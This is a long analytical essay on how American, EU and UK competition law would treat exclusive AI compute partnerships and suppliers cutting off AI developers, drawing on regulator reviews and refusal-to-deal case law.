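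The strongest evidence is that leaving a cloud provider is difficult. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. The evidence that partnerships left other developers short of compute is weaker. In a 2023 internal document, one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods but couldn't sign long contracts. According to another internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and this encouraged hoarding. These documents show that smaller customers couldn't get enough GPUs, but not that a cloud company held them back to protect its partner from competition.

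The staff didn't try to prove that the partnerships had harmed competition. They had heard only from the five companies, and wrote that a proper analysis would also need evidence from others in the market. The law firm Troutman (2025) notes that commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, who is now the FTC's chair, partly dissented from the report.

### How the British reviews ended

The CMA examined the same three partnerships but could act only if they counted as mergers. A partnership counts as a merger only if the investor gains at least "material influence" over the developer's policy. The developer must also have enough turnover in the United Kingdom, or the two companies must together supply more than 25% of some product or service there.

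Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small for the CMA to review under UK merger rules. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, as it explained in a statement quoted in The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. Amazon did have some unusual rights, including a right to hear first about a possible change of control at Anthropic so that it could make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. In November 2024, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google supplied compute to Anthropic, but not exclusively.

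Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was harder to dismiss. The CMA believed, and Microsoft agreed, that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but it was too late to review the original investment. The CMA could intervene only if Microsoft had since gone from influencing OpenAI's policy to controlling it. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft hadn't, partly because it had given OpenAI more freedom in sourcing compute six weeks earlier.

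The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI contains the best official evidence that an exclusive supplier can put pressure on a developer. The CMA concluded from internal documents and OpenAI's submissions that Microsoft's control of compute allowed it to exert "significant pressure" on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The public version of the decision omits the details of this conduct.

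Early in the investigation, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft couldn't materially influence it, but by September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. OpenAI was renegotiating its compute contract around that time, so it had a reason to stress its dependence, but the CMA also found support for the later account in Microsoft's documents.

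The CMA decided only that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a merger it could review. It stated that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns, though news reports often describe such decisions as clearing a partnership.

### Nvidia's investments and scarce chips

Nvidia sells chips to almost every AI developer and has invested in some of them, including OpenAI and xAI. Jing argues that Nvidia could give these companies priority when chips are scarce, or charge them less. Academic and non-profit developers would be especially vulnerable, since Nvidia is unlikely to invest in them. She acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured the companies it owns shares in.

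Jing also suggests that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require such favouritism. This overstates the duty, because American law gives directors wide discretion over how to run a business. Favouritism could also cost Nvidia money by driving other customers to AMD or Google.

A supplier would make only a modest direct gain by favouring a developer in which it owns a small stake. Suppose Nvidia owns 2% of a developer, and one extra chip would raise the developer's value by $50,000. Nvidia's stake would gain $1,000, so another customer could outbid the developer by offering slightly more than $1,000 above the usual price. But if Nvidia charges everyone the same price and sells every chip it can get, it loses no revenue by choosing the developer, so even $1,000 is a reason to do so.

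Nvidia seems to take the legal risk seriously. *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (The Datatech Times, 29 August 2026) reported that Nvidia had halted a financing scheme that involved sharing revenue with AI cloud providers, less than two months after launching it. If Nvidia receives part of a cloud company's revenue, it has an extra reason to send scarce chips to that company. It could also make financing conditional on the company not buying AMD's chips, although there is no evidence that it did. The reported pause doesn't show that the scheme was illegal, because a company may drop a lawful scheme that would be expensive to defend.

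### Investments that exclusivity makes possible

Exclusivity can persuade a supplier to build something it otherwise wouldn't. By 2020 Microsoft had built OpenAI one of the five most powerful publicly known supercomputers, designed specifically to train OpenAI's models. Few other customers needed such a machine at the time, so Microsoft could have lost a lot of money if OpenAI had moved to Google.

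Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre for one developer, which will pay $3 billion a year. If the developer leaves after two years and the site then earns only $1 billion a year, the cloud company collects $9 billion over five years and makes a loss. If the developer has to stay for all five years, the cloud company collects $15 billion and can afford to build.

However, the developer can make this investment worthwhile by promising five years of payments, without also promising to buy only from this supplier. The case for exclusivity is stronger when competitors could benefit from the supplier's investment for free. Microsoft gave OpenAI money and engineering help as well as compute. If Amazon could have sold the resulting models immediately, Microsoft would have paid to improve a competitor's cloud service.

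The CMA accepts that partnerships can help developers obtain scarce compute and bring models to market sooner. But a supplier needs exclusivity less when it could easily find another use for the data centre. One cloud company told its managers that if its AI partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it internally. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment came in the same agreement that ended Microsoft's right of first refusal, so suppliers no longer seem to need exclusive rights over compute to win very large orders. It is harder to know whether Microsoft would have taken the risk on OpenAI in 2019 without such rights.

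### American law on exclusive dealing

Most exclusive contracts are legal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits them only if they restrain competition unreasonably. Section 3 of the Clayton Act (1914) applies to a company that sells or leases goods, or discounts them, on condition that the buyer doesn't use a competitor's goods. It prohibits this if the effect "may be to substantially lessen competition" or tend to create a monopoly.

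The leading case involved fuel for a power station. In *Tampa Electric Co. v. Nashville Coal Co.* (1961), a Florida electricity company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new plant from one supplier for 20 years. The supplier backed out and argued that the contract was illegal. The Supreme Court disagreed and set out three steps for judging such contracts:

1. Identify the product that the contract covers.
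2. Identify the area in which sellers operate and to which the buyer could realistically turn for supplies.
3. Ask whether the contract closes a substantial share of that market to competitors.

About 700 producers could have supplied the coal, and the contract covered less than 1% of the market. The Court also recognised that an electricity company benefits from a steady supply of fuel. An AI developer benefits from a steady supply of compute in much the same way.

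The law sets no fixed threshold for a substantial share. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court wrote that a section 1 violation usually requires a share of roughly 40% or 50%, but that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can violate section 2 at a lower share. Courts also consider how long the contracts last and whether competitors have other ways to reach customers. In *Omega Environmental v. Gilbarco* (1997), another appeals court upheld contracts covering 38% of a market, partly because dealers could leave on 60 days' notice.

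Whether a lawsuit against an exclusive contract succeeds can depend heavily on how the court defines the market. Suppose AI companies buy 100 units of compute a year, of which OpenAI buys 15. An exclusive contract with OpenAI would close 15% of that market to other suppliers, which is probably too little for the lawsuit to succeed. But suppose the court counts only clusters large enough to train frontier models, which make up 40 of the 100 units, and OpenAI buys 14 of those. The contract would then close 35% of the market, and the lawsuit would have a much better chance.

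A contract can break the law without being completely exclusive. In *ZF Meritor v. Eaton* (2012), truck makers had signed long contracts to buy most of their transmissions from Eaton, and an appeals court upheld a verdict against Eaton. A developer that promises 80% of its compute spending to one cloud company is in a similar position to the truck makers. Jing reports that OpenAI threatened antitrust action over its spending requirements.

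The rules on exclusive contracts are often easier to use than the law on refusals to deal, which mostly protects a company's freedom to choose its customers. A plaintiff can point to a written agreement instead of guessing at the supplier's motives, and under section 1 of the Sherman Act it does not have to prove that the supplier is a monopolist. A judge can strike out the exclusivity term without ordering anyone to supply a rival or deciding what the compute should cost.

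A developer with a ten-year contract is fairly safe from a cut-off, but if the contract is exclusive, it also prevents other suppliers from serving that developer for ten years. A 90-day notice clause like the one between SpaceX and Anthropic gives the developer little security, but would make an exclusivity term easier to defend in court.

### Whether section 3 covers cloud services

Section 3 of the Clayton Act applies to "goods, wares, merchandise, machinery, supplies, or other commodities", and courts have consistently refused to apply it to services. Nvidia's chips are clearly goods, so section 3 would apply if Nvidia sold them on condition that the buyer not use AMD's. A developer that pays Amazon for computing time receives a service, so section 3 probably doesn't cover ordinary cloud contracts.

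A lease of identified machines, such as the Nvidia chips in a SpaceX data centre, is more likely to fall under section 3, which covers leases of machinery. A court would probably ask whether the developer was mainly paying for the chips or for the building, electricity and staff that keep them running. Even if the lease qualified, a promise not to use Google's cloud would restrict the developer's use of a competing service, not a competing product. Section 3 also restricts only what buyers may promise, so it doesn't cover a cloud company's promise to serve only one developer.

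Cloud contracts fall outside section 3 of the Clayton Act, but this has limited effect because section 1 of the Sherman Act covers services as well as goods, and exclusivity promises by sellers as well as buyers. Courts now apply much the same foreclosure test under both laws.

A supplier that gives a partner priority without any exclusivity would be harder to challenge. Any sale of scarce chips leaves another customer without them, and courts are unlikely to treat an ordinary sale as illegal for that reason. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if the partner had reserved a large share of the market's capacity and left much of it idle.

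Section 1 does not apply when a company reserves chips for its own AI team, because there is no agreement. If Google kept all its spare TPUs for Gemini, Anthropic would have no exclusive contract to challenge. It would have to show that Google was unlawfully monopolising a market by refusing to supply it with TPUs.

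## What United States law forbids

A developer cut off by a supplier acting alone has to rely mainly on section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to. American courts used to apply it fairly readily to companies that refused to supply competitors, but since 2004 they have allowed few such claims. A developer that lost its compute would also have to prove that its supplier was a monopolist, and most sellers of compute are not.

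### What a plaintiff must prove

Gorsuch (2013), in *Novell v. Microsoft Corporation*, an opinion he wrote as an appeals judge before joining the Supreme Court, listed what a company must prove to win a monopolisation case:

1. The defendant can raise prices substantially above the competitive level without losing so much business that the increase doesn't pay.
2. It gained or kept that power through anticompetitive conduct. A better product or good luck doesn't count.
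3. That conduct caused the plaintiff's losses.

Plaintiffs usually prove monopoly power indirectly, by defining a market and showing that the defendant has most of it and that newcomers would struggle to enter. Courts have no fixed threshold, but they often cite Judge Learned Hand's remark in the 1945 *Alcoa* case that 90% of a market is enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% is doubtful, and 33% is certainly too little.

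To prove attempted monopolisation, a plaintiff must show that a company behaved anticompetitively, intended to gain a monopoly and came dangerously close to getting one. A company with a 10% market share is seldom that close, even if its managers wanted a monopoly.

### Decisions in favour of excluded rivals

The Justice Department's 2008 report *Competition And Monopoly*, which the department withdrew as policy a year later, traces the duty to share a facility back to the 1912 *Terminal Railroad* case. A group of railways controlled the facilities that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. The Supreme Court allowed the group to continue if it either admitted other railways or charged them fees that put them on a nearly equal footing. The case involved competitors acting together, not a single owner, but lower courts later based the essential facilities doctrine on it.

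In *Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court confirmed that a private company may normally choose its customers, "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly". In 1927 it applied that qualification to Kodak, a vertically integrated supplier that had opened its own shops and stopped giving an independent dealer the usual trade discount on photographic supplies. The Court held that a jury could find this illegal.

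*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) is probably the most helpful precedent for a developer that has lost its compute. Otter Tail sold electricity directly to consumers in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas, under 10- to 20-year franchises. When the franchises in four towns ran out, residents voted to set up municipal electric systems. Otter Tail refused to sell these systems wholesale power or to carry power to them from other suppliers. Two of the towns could use other lines, so Otter Tail delayed them with lawsuits instead. Of the other two, Elbow Lake built its own power plant, and Hankinson gave up and renewed the franchise.

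The Supreme Court ruled against Otter Tail by four votes to three. The company had argued that more towns would leave if it couldn't refuse to supply those that did. Justice Douglas replied that, under the Sherman Act, a company is supposed to protect itself through better service, lower costs and greater efficiency. The dissenting justices would have left the matter to the federal electricity regulator. Otter Tail had the capacity to supply the towns but refused, to protect a business in which it competed with them, much as a cloud company might refuse Anthropic. But Elbow Lake and Hankinson had no other lines to use, whereas Anthropic has several suppliers.

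*MCI v. AT&T* (1983) concerned a long-distance telephone company that needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers. A federal appeals court set out what has become the standard test for an essential facility. The plaintiff must show that:

1. a monopolist controls the facility;
2. a competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist denies the competitor the use of it;
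4. the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. The two sold a joint ticket for all four areas until the larger company ended the arrangement. It then refused to sell Highlands any lift tickets, even at full retail price, and turned away skiers with Highlands vouchers worth that price. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company because the jury could reasonably conclude that the company had given up profitable sales without a valid business reason. Gorsuch notes that the larger company eventually gained control of all four areas anyway.

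Jing suggests that Nvidia could break the *Aspen Skiing* rule by refusing chips to companies in which it has no stake. The rule comes from section 2 of the Sherman Act, although Jing places it in section 2 of the Clayton Act. The Clayton Act section concerns price discrimination. It could matter if Nvidia charged competing buyers different prices for the same chip, but it expressly allows sellers to choose their own customers.

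### *Trinko* and *linkLine*

According to an article in Antitrust magazine, *Aspen Skiing* was the leading authority on refusals to deal in 1986. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court described that decision as "at or near the outer boundary" of what section 2 forbids. The ski company had ended a voluntary arrangement with a rival, which the Court took as a sign that it was giving up profit to harm that rival. Verizon, the defendant in *Trinko*, dealt with its competitors only because a law required it to, so its slowness in serving them was much weaker evidence of a plan to exclude them.

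In *Trinko*, the Court neither accepted nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine. It added that the doctrine would not apply where regulation already provided for access, as it did in Verizon's case. No American regulator can order a company to share AI compute, so this limit would not protect SpaceX or Nvidia.

In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), a case about AT&T's charges to internet providers, the Court confirmed that a company with no duty to supply a rival is also free to set the terms if it does. A supplier that delivers chips late, offers older ones or doubles the rent therefore has the same protection as one that refuses to deal at all. In *Refusals to Deal*, Shulman treats *Trinko* and *linkLine* as one body of law, which he calls "TrinkLine", and asks whether it leaves any limits on a monopolist's refusals.

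### Novell's complaint against Microsoft

In June 1994 Microsoft gave software companies an early version of Windows 95, with instructions for using some of its functions. Novell wanted to use these functions in its word processor, WordPerfect, which competed with Microsoft Word. In October Microsoft withdrew its support for them. Bill Gates wrote in an email that waiting to publish them would give Microsoft's own office programs "a real advantage". Novell had to write replacement code and released its software nine months after Windows 95.

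Gorsuch ruled for Microsoft and interpreted *Aspen Skiing* narrowly. Under his reading, a plaintiff must first show that it had a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement with the monopolist. It must then show that the monopolist gave up short-term profit by ending the arrangement, and that doing so was irrational except as a way to harm competition. Novell met only the first condition. Withdrawing the functions might have reduced Windows sales, but it increased sales of Microsoft's office programs, and Gorsuch considered the company's profits as a whole.

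He also gave little weight to Gates' email. Companies normally want to beat their competitors, and a rule based on hostile intent would mostly punish executives who wrote carelessly. In an American lawsuit, an engineer's message about starving a rival of chips might therefore be less useful than the supplier's accounts.

The American Antitrust Institute urged the full appeals court to reconsider, objecting that Microsoft could win without a legitimate reason for withdrawing the functions, because doing so was profitable overall. The objection is strong because Microsoft's extra profit came at least partly from delaying competing programs. A vertically integrated supplier can nearly always point to such a gain.

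Other appeals courts don't have to follow the ruling. *Competing Refusal-To-Deal Tests At 7th, 9th Circs* (Sandrock, 2019) describes differences between the tests used by the appeals courts based in Chicago and San Francisco. In *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), the Chicago court let Viamedia pursue a claim that Comcast had cut off its access to a system for selling television advertising in order to take over Viamedia's customers. Some judges also want proof that the monopolist refused its rival something it was still selling to others. Gorsuch left open whether a plaintiff must prove this.

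### Facebook's rules for app developers

The D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023) concerned a policy similar to the terms that AI companies now use. Facebook let other companies' apps connect to its network, for example so that people could find their friends on a new app. From 2013 until 2018, it barred developers from using this access to promote products that copied Facebook's core services without its permission. In 2020, forty-six states, the District of Columbia and Guam sued, alleging that Facebook had used its rules to cut off or weaken potential competitors.

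The court rejected the claim. It held that even a dominant company doesn't generally have to lend its facilities to potential competitors, and that giving them worse access is only another form of refusal. The exception in *Aspen Skiing* didn't cover apps that had no earlier dealings with Facebook. The states had identified seven companies that Facebook cut off, out of more than 10 million connected apps and websites. The court saw no point in ordering Facebook to reconnect them, since they had closed or changed their business.

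Michael Kades, then a senior Justice Department official, argued that the trial judge in the Facebook case had overlooked an important difference between withholding an asset from someone and offering it on condition that they don't deal with the owner's competitors. Courts judge such conditions under the more demanding rules on exclusive dealing, but the appeals court found that Facebook's rules still left developers free to build apps for other networks.

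According to Brookings, Google forbids developers to use its AI services to build competing models, and OpenAI has a similar rule for its models' output. Courts that followed the Facebook ruling would probably allow these companies to turn away new customers on that ground. An existing customer has a better argument. Cursor was a long-standing OpenAI customer, and unlike Facebook's app developers it paid for access, so OpenAI would lose revenue by cutting it off. But Cursor would still have to show that OpenAI was a monopolist or close to becoming one.

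### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

Monopoly power is especially hard to prove in a market that changes quickly. On 18 November 2025, a federal judge rejected the FTC's separate case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) explains that the FTC lost because Meta, which now competes with TikTok and YouTube, no longer had monopoly power. The FTC has appealed. If other courts take the same approach, a supplier that dominated AI compute in 2026 but had lost that position by the time of the trial might escape an order to change its conduct.

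In cases brought by the government, courts have found that Google holds illegal monopolies in general search and digital advertising, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The judge in the search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. That case was mainly about Google's payments to be the default search engine, so a court may order a company to help its rivals even when its violation was something other than refusing to help them.

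Musk, whose company would be the defendant in any case over Anthropic's lease, is suing OpenAI and Microsoft under antitrust law. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported in July that a California judge's order could lead the court to consider those claims. They thought Musk was the only private plaintiff so far to have broadly challenged the alliances between AI companies.

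### Business reasons and pretext

A supplier can defend a refusal by giving a legitimate business reason, and the plaintiff can respond that the reason is a pretext. Otter Tail argued that it had to keep its lines free for its own customers, but the courts found no engineering obstacle to supplying the towns.

Kodak made it harder for independent companies that repaired its copiers to buy spare parts. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a jury should decide whether this was legal. The Court said a company can generally refuse to deal with competitors, but only "if there are legitimate competitive reasons for the refusal". Kodak lost at trial and argued on appeal that it was protecting its patents. The appeals court presumed this reason was valid, but concluded that the jury would have seen it as a pretext, noting that Kodak had patents on only some of the parts.

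Another appeals court declined to follow that reasoning in a similar case about Xerox. It held that a patent owner may normally refuse to sell a patented product whatever its motive. Nvidia would cite the Xerox ruling if it refused to sell its chips. The ruling would help a data centre owner less, because its tenants are paying for chips, electricity and space.

In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the appeals court required the government to show first that Microsoft's conduct harmed competition. If Microsoft then offered a convincing justification, the government had to disprove it or show that the harm outweighed the benefit. Microsoft gave technical reasons for sometimes overriding a user's choice of web browser, and the court accepted them because the government did not rebut them. But Microsoft gave no good reason for making its own browser impossible to remove in the usual way,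 so the court held that this was illegal.

A supplier of compute could defend a cut-off by saying that it needs the chips for its own model, that the customer has broken the contract, or that the customer's AI is dangerous. A court could test the last reason against the supplier's other conduct. If SpaceX cut off Anthropic over a safety incident but kept running Grok after a similar one, or leased the chips to another developer with a worse safety record, a jury might well disbelieve the safety explanation.

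However, a false reason isn't enough for the plaintiff to win. Novell accused Microsoft of inventing technical reasons for withdrawing the Windows functions. Gorsuch answered that Novell would have suffered the same delay if Microsoft had told the truth, so the refusal, not the deception, had caused the harm. If SpaceX had no duty to supply Anthropic, it could lie about its reasons without breaking section 2.

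### If SpaceX ended Anthropic's lease to help Grok

Anthropic would probably lose this case because SpaceX isn't a monopolist. The three largest cloud companies have most of the market. Even if a court looked only at the compute that Anthropic buys, SpaceX's share would be between a fifth and a half, and courts don't normally treat one buyer's purchases as a market in antitrust cases.

Almost any supplier can charge more during a shortage, so Anthropic couldn't prove that SpaceX has a monopoly just by showing that it pays much more for short-term compute than for long-term contracts.

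Anthropic could make a more inventive argument, based on the Kodak case, that it was locked in once it had moved its work to SpaceX's data centres. In that case, the Supreme Court accepted that Kodak might have a monopoly over parts for its own copiers, although it competed with other copier makers, because owners who had already bought a Kodak machine were locked in. Later courts have mostly limited this theory to suppliers that changed their policy after customers had committed, whereas Anthropic knew about the 90-day notice clause when it signed.

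A claim of attempted monopolisation would also fail, because Grok is far from a monopoly. According to Menlo Ventures, all companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received only 12% of business spending on AI models in 2025. The claim would fail even if Musk wanted a monopoly and had said so.

If Anthropic could somehow prove monopoly power, the rest of its case would be stronger. SpaceX chose to lease the chips and earns billions of dollars from them, so their arrangement resembles the one in *Aspen Skiing*. Anthropic's case would be stronger still if SpaceX kept renting similar chips to Google. SpaceX's contractual right to give notice wouldn't automatically protect it from antitrust law, but a jury might be less suspicious of a company that used a right both sides had negotiated.

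The result would then depend on whether evicting Anthropic reduced SpaceX's profits. If SpaceX found a new tenant immediately at the same rent, the eviction would be legal under Gorsuch's test, because SpaceX would have given up no profit. If the chips sat idle for three months, SpaceX would lose billions of dollars, and the case would look much more like *Aspen Skiing*. The test therefore mainly covers cut-offs that lose money, which suppliers have less reason to make. The test could still matter if SpaceX accepted a large loss in the hope of taking a lasting lead in AI.

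Even a strong claim might not keep Anthropic's models running, because a lawsuit can take years. Novell lost its final appeal on this claim 19 years after Microsoft withdrew the Windows functions. Anthropic could ask for a preliminary injunction, which would order the supplier to keep supplying it until the trial, but Anthropic would have to show that it was likely to win.

### If Nvidia stopped supplying a cloud company that designs its own chips

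Suppose Nvidia stopped selling GPUs to Amazon or Google because the buyer's own chips had become a threat. Nvidia's share of the GPU market and its profit margin would make it easier for the buyer to prove monopoly power. Nvidia would reply that the market should include all AI chips. If GPUs did 70% of the world's AI computing and chips such as Google's TPUs did the other 30%, Nvidia's share would fall from 80% of the GPU market to 56% of the wider one, and the outcome would be much less certain. The buyer could answer that many customers can't use other chips without rewriting software they built on CUDA.

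Nvidia has sold chips to these companies voluntarily for years and would still be selling the same chips to others, so the buyer could easily show an existing arrangement. Whether Nvidia had given up any profit would depend on whether chips were scarce. A customer that spends $10 billion a year on its chips brings in more than $7 billion of gross profit. During a shortage, Nvidia could sell those chips to someone else at the same price and lose no profit, so the claim would probably fail under Gorsuch's test. If Nvidia had chips to spare and still refused, it would be giving up billions of dollars in profit, and a judge would be much more likely to let the case go to trial.

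The buyer would also have to explain how the refusal protected Nvidia's monopoly. At first the refusal might weaken that monopoly, because a company that can't get Nvidia's chips has to rely more on its own. The buyer's best answer would be that many customers want a cloud that offers both kinds of chip. If those customers left for a cloud with Nvidia's GPUs, the buyer would have fewer users for its own chips and less money to improve them.

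Nvidia would take a greater legal risk if it offered to resume supply once the buyer abandoned its own designs. Courts could treat the offer as an attempt to restrict a competitor by contract, and the rules on exclusive dealing might apply.

The essential facilities doctrine gives both plaintiffs another possible argument, if a court still accepts it:

| What the plaintiff must show | Anthropic against SpaceX | A cloud company against Nvidia |
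|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | Very doubtful, because many companies rent out compute | Likely, if the market is limited to GPUs |
| The plaintiff can't reasonably duplicate it | Arguable: Anthropic can lease other sites, but perhaps not in time | Difficult, because the plaintiff already designs its own chips |
| The owner denies access | Clear once the supply ends | Clear, unless the plaintiff can still get enough Nvidia chips from others |
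| The owner could provide access | Easy to show from the existing lease, unless SpaceX needs the chips for Grok | Easy to show when chips are plentiful, but not in a shortage |

### The FTC's powers and its Microsoft inquiry

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and can cover some conduct that the Sherman Act doesn't. Only the FTC can enforce it, so a developer would have to persuade the agency to act. The FTC could order a supplier to change its behaviour but couldn't award the developer triple damages.

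Courts have been wary of using section 5 to make companies deal with each other. *Antitrust Law* (Collins, 2014), a set of readings for a Yale course, includes *Official Airline Guides v. FTC* (1980) among the seminal cases. The FTC had objected when a publisher with a monopoly over flight schedules refused to list small airlines' connecting flights. An appeals court overturned the FTC's order because upholding it would have given the agency too much power to replace a company's business judgement with its own. The publisher didn't compete with the airlines, so the FTC might have a better chance against a supplier that harmed its own rival.

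The FTC's most relevant current inquiry concerns Microsoft. Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (November 2024) reported that the agency had prepared a detailed demand for information after more than a year of informal interviews. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that most of the agency's questions were about software licences. About a third dealt with AI, including a concern that Microsoft had dropped some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. The FTC also asked about Microsoft's data centres and its difficulty finding enough compute for customers.

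The inquiry continued under President Trump. By February 2026 the FTC had sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, asking whether Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on other companies' clouds and how it bundles AI and security software with those products. The agency had made no final decision. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in late October American technology leaders were still calling on regulators to act, which suggests that the inquiry hadn't yet led to a case.

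Microsoft could argue that *linkLine* lets it charge competing clouds more for Windows, so the FTC would have good reason to focus on bundling, which courts have judged more strictly. A successful case could make it easier for businesses to leave Microsoft's cloud, but it probably wouldn't establish a duty to supply chips to a rival AI developer.

### Contract claims

A developer that loses its compute may have a much simpler claim for breach of contract, because it wouldn't need to define a market or prove that the supplier was a monopolist. If SpaceX gave Anthropic 30 days' notice when the contract required 90, Anthropic could sue for the extra cost of replacing the compute for the missing 60 days. At the full rent of $3.1 billion a month, and if replacement compute cost 50% more, that would be about $3.1 billion.

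Large supply contracts often cap such damages or exclude lost profits, though, and courts don't triple them. Courts also seldom order a company to keep performing a complicated contract when money would be an adequate remedy. Anthropic might argue that its loss of position in AI research can't be measured in money. But if SpaceX gave the full 90 days' notice when the contract allowed it, Anthropic would probably have no contract claim.

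## What European and British law forbids

A developer whose supplier cut off its compute would have a better chance of a legal remedy in Europe than in the United States, provided the supplier was large enough. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. The European Commission and national competition authorities enforce it, and companies can also sue in national courts. The EU's Court of Justice presumes that a company with 50% of a market is dominant, and European judges have accepted dominance at just under 40%. American courts often doubt that even a 60% share is enough for a monopoly.

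But Article 102 has no equivalent of the American rule on attempted monopolisation, so a company that isn't yet dominant can normally refuse supply to anyone, even if it hopes to become dominant by doing so.

### Refusals to supply from 1974 to 2021

*Commercial Solvents* (1974) closely resembles what AI developers fear. An American company controlled the supply of a raw material for a tuberculosis drug, and its Italian subsidiary sold the material to Zoja, which made the drug. The company then decided to make the drug itself and refused to supply Zoja. The Court of Justice held that a dominant supplier can't reserve a raw material for its own product if this risks eliminating a customer that competes with it. The company could easily have supplied Zoja as well as meeting its own needs, since Zoja needed only about 5–6% of the company's production.

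Later judgments made such claims harder to win. In *Magill* (1995), television companies refused to let a magazine publish their weekly listings. Wolters Kluwer's *Android Auto* lists the circumstances that made this an abuse: the listings were indispensable, and the refusal had no objective justification, was likely to eliminate all competition in the market for guides, and prevented a new product that consumers wanted.

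The strictest test comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper, *Der Standard*, and wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to include it in its early-morning home deliveries for a fee. The Court held that a refusal would be an abuse only if:

1. it was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the market for daily newspapers;
2. Mediaprint could not objectively justify it;
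3. home delivery was indispensable to Bronner's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could still sell his newspaper by post and in shops and kiosks. He also had to show that a second delivery network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper with sales comparable to Mediaprint's, not just that *Der Standard* sold too few copies to pay for one. By that standard, a small AI start-up couldn't call a data centre indispensable just because it couldn't afford to build one, if a company as large as Google or Amazon could profitably build another.

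In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's lower court relaxed some of these conditions. Microsoft, which had over 90% of the market for PC operating systems, had refused to give Sun Microsystems the information it needed to make its server software work well with Windows. The court accepted that the information was indispensable, even though competitors without it still had some customers. The Commission only had to show that the refusal risked eliminating effective competition, so it could act before Microsoft's competitors had left the market. Gorsuch later ruled for Microsoft in *Novell*, a similar American case.

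*Slovak Telekom* (2021) concerned a telephone company that had a legal duty to share its local lines but offered competitors unfair terms. The Court held that the Commission didn't have to prove the lines were indispensable, because the *Bronner* conditions protect a company's freedom to decide whether to deal with competitors, and regulation had already taken that freedom away from Slovak Telekom. In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court had treated similar regulation as a reason not to apply antitrust law.

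The Court added that the *Bronner* conditions don't apply when a company gives access but imposes unfair terms. The Court of Justice of the EU took a similar approach in its 2024 judgment on Google's shopping service, because Google let competitors appear in its search results but displayed its own service more prominently. A dominant cloud company that delivered chips late to a rival might therefore be easier to challenge than one that had never agreed to supply the rival. Under American law, by contrast, a company that has no duty to supply a rival is generally free to offer it poor terms or service.

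### The *Android Auto* judgment

In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's built-in screen. Google offered developers templates for making media and messaging apps compatible, but it had none for charging apps and refused to make one. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, fined Google more than €102 million.

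JuicePass didn't need Android Auto to survive, because drivers could use the app on their phones and Enel managed over 60% of Italy's electric vehicle charging stations. *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (Castillo de la Torre, 2025) explains that the AGCM had tried to satisfy the *Bronner* conditions anyway, by arguing that drivers had no other convenient and safe way to use the app.

The Court of Justice of the EU made this argument unnecessary in February 2025. Under its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a refusal can be an abuse even if access is not indispensable, provided that the dominant company developed the platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it" and access makes the other company's app more attractive to consumers. The refusal must also be capable of hindering competition, which is possible even if Enel and its competitors kept growing without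 access. Italy's highest administrative court later upheld the AGCM's decision, as Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision* reports.

The strict *Bronner* test exists partly to protect investment, but the Court thought this concern didn't justify applying the test to a platform that its owner had built for others to use too. According to Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025), one of the Court's reasons was that a company that already admits some outsiders doesn't fundamentally change its economic model by admitting more.

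Some competition lawyers think the Court has almost abolished the older test. Chillin'Competition's *NEW PAPER* (2025) concludes that *Bronner* would have been decided differently under the new reasoning, which is plausible because Mediaprint was already delivering another publisher's newspaper. *How Android Auto Reshapes the Law of Refusal to Deal* argues that the *Magill* and *Bronner* conditions now matter only when a dominant company runs a fully closed system. *Platform and infrastructure competition after Android Auto* (Stylianou, 2026) suggests that the Court may have moved "too far too fast".

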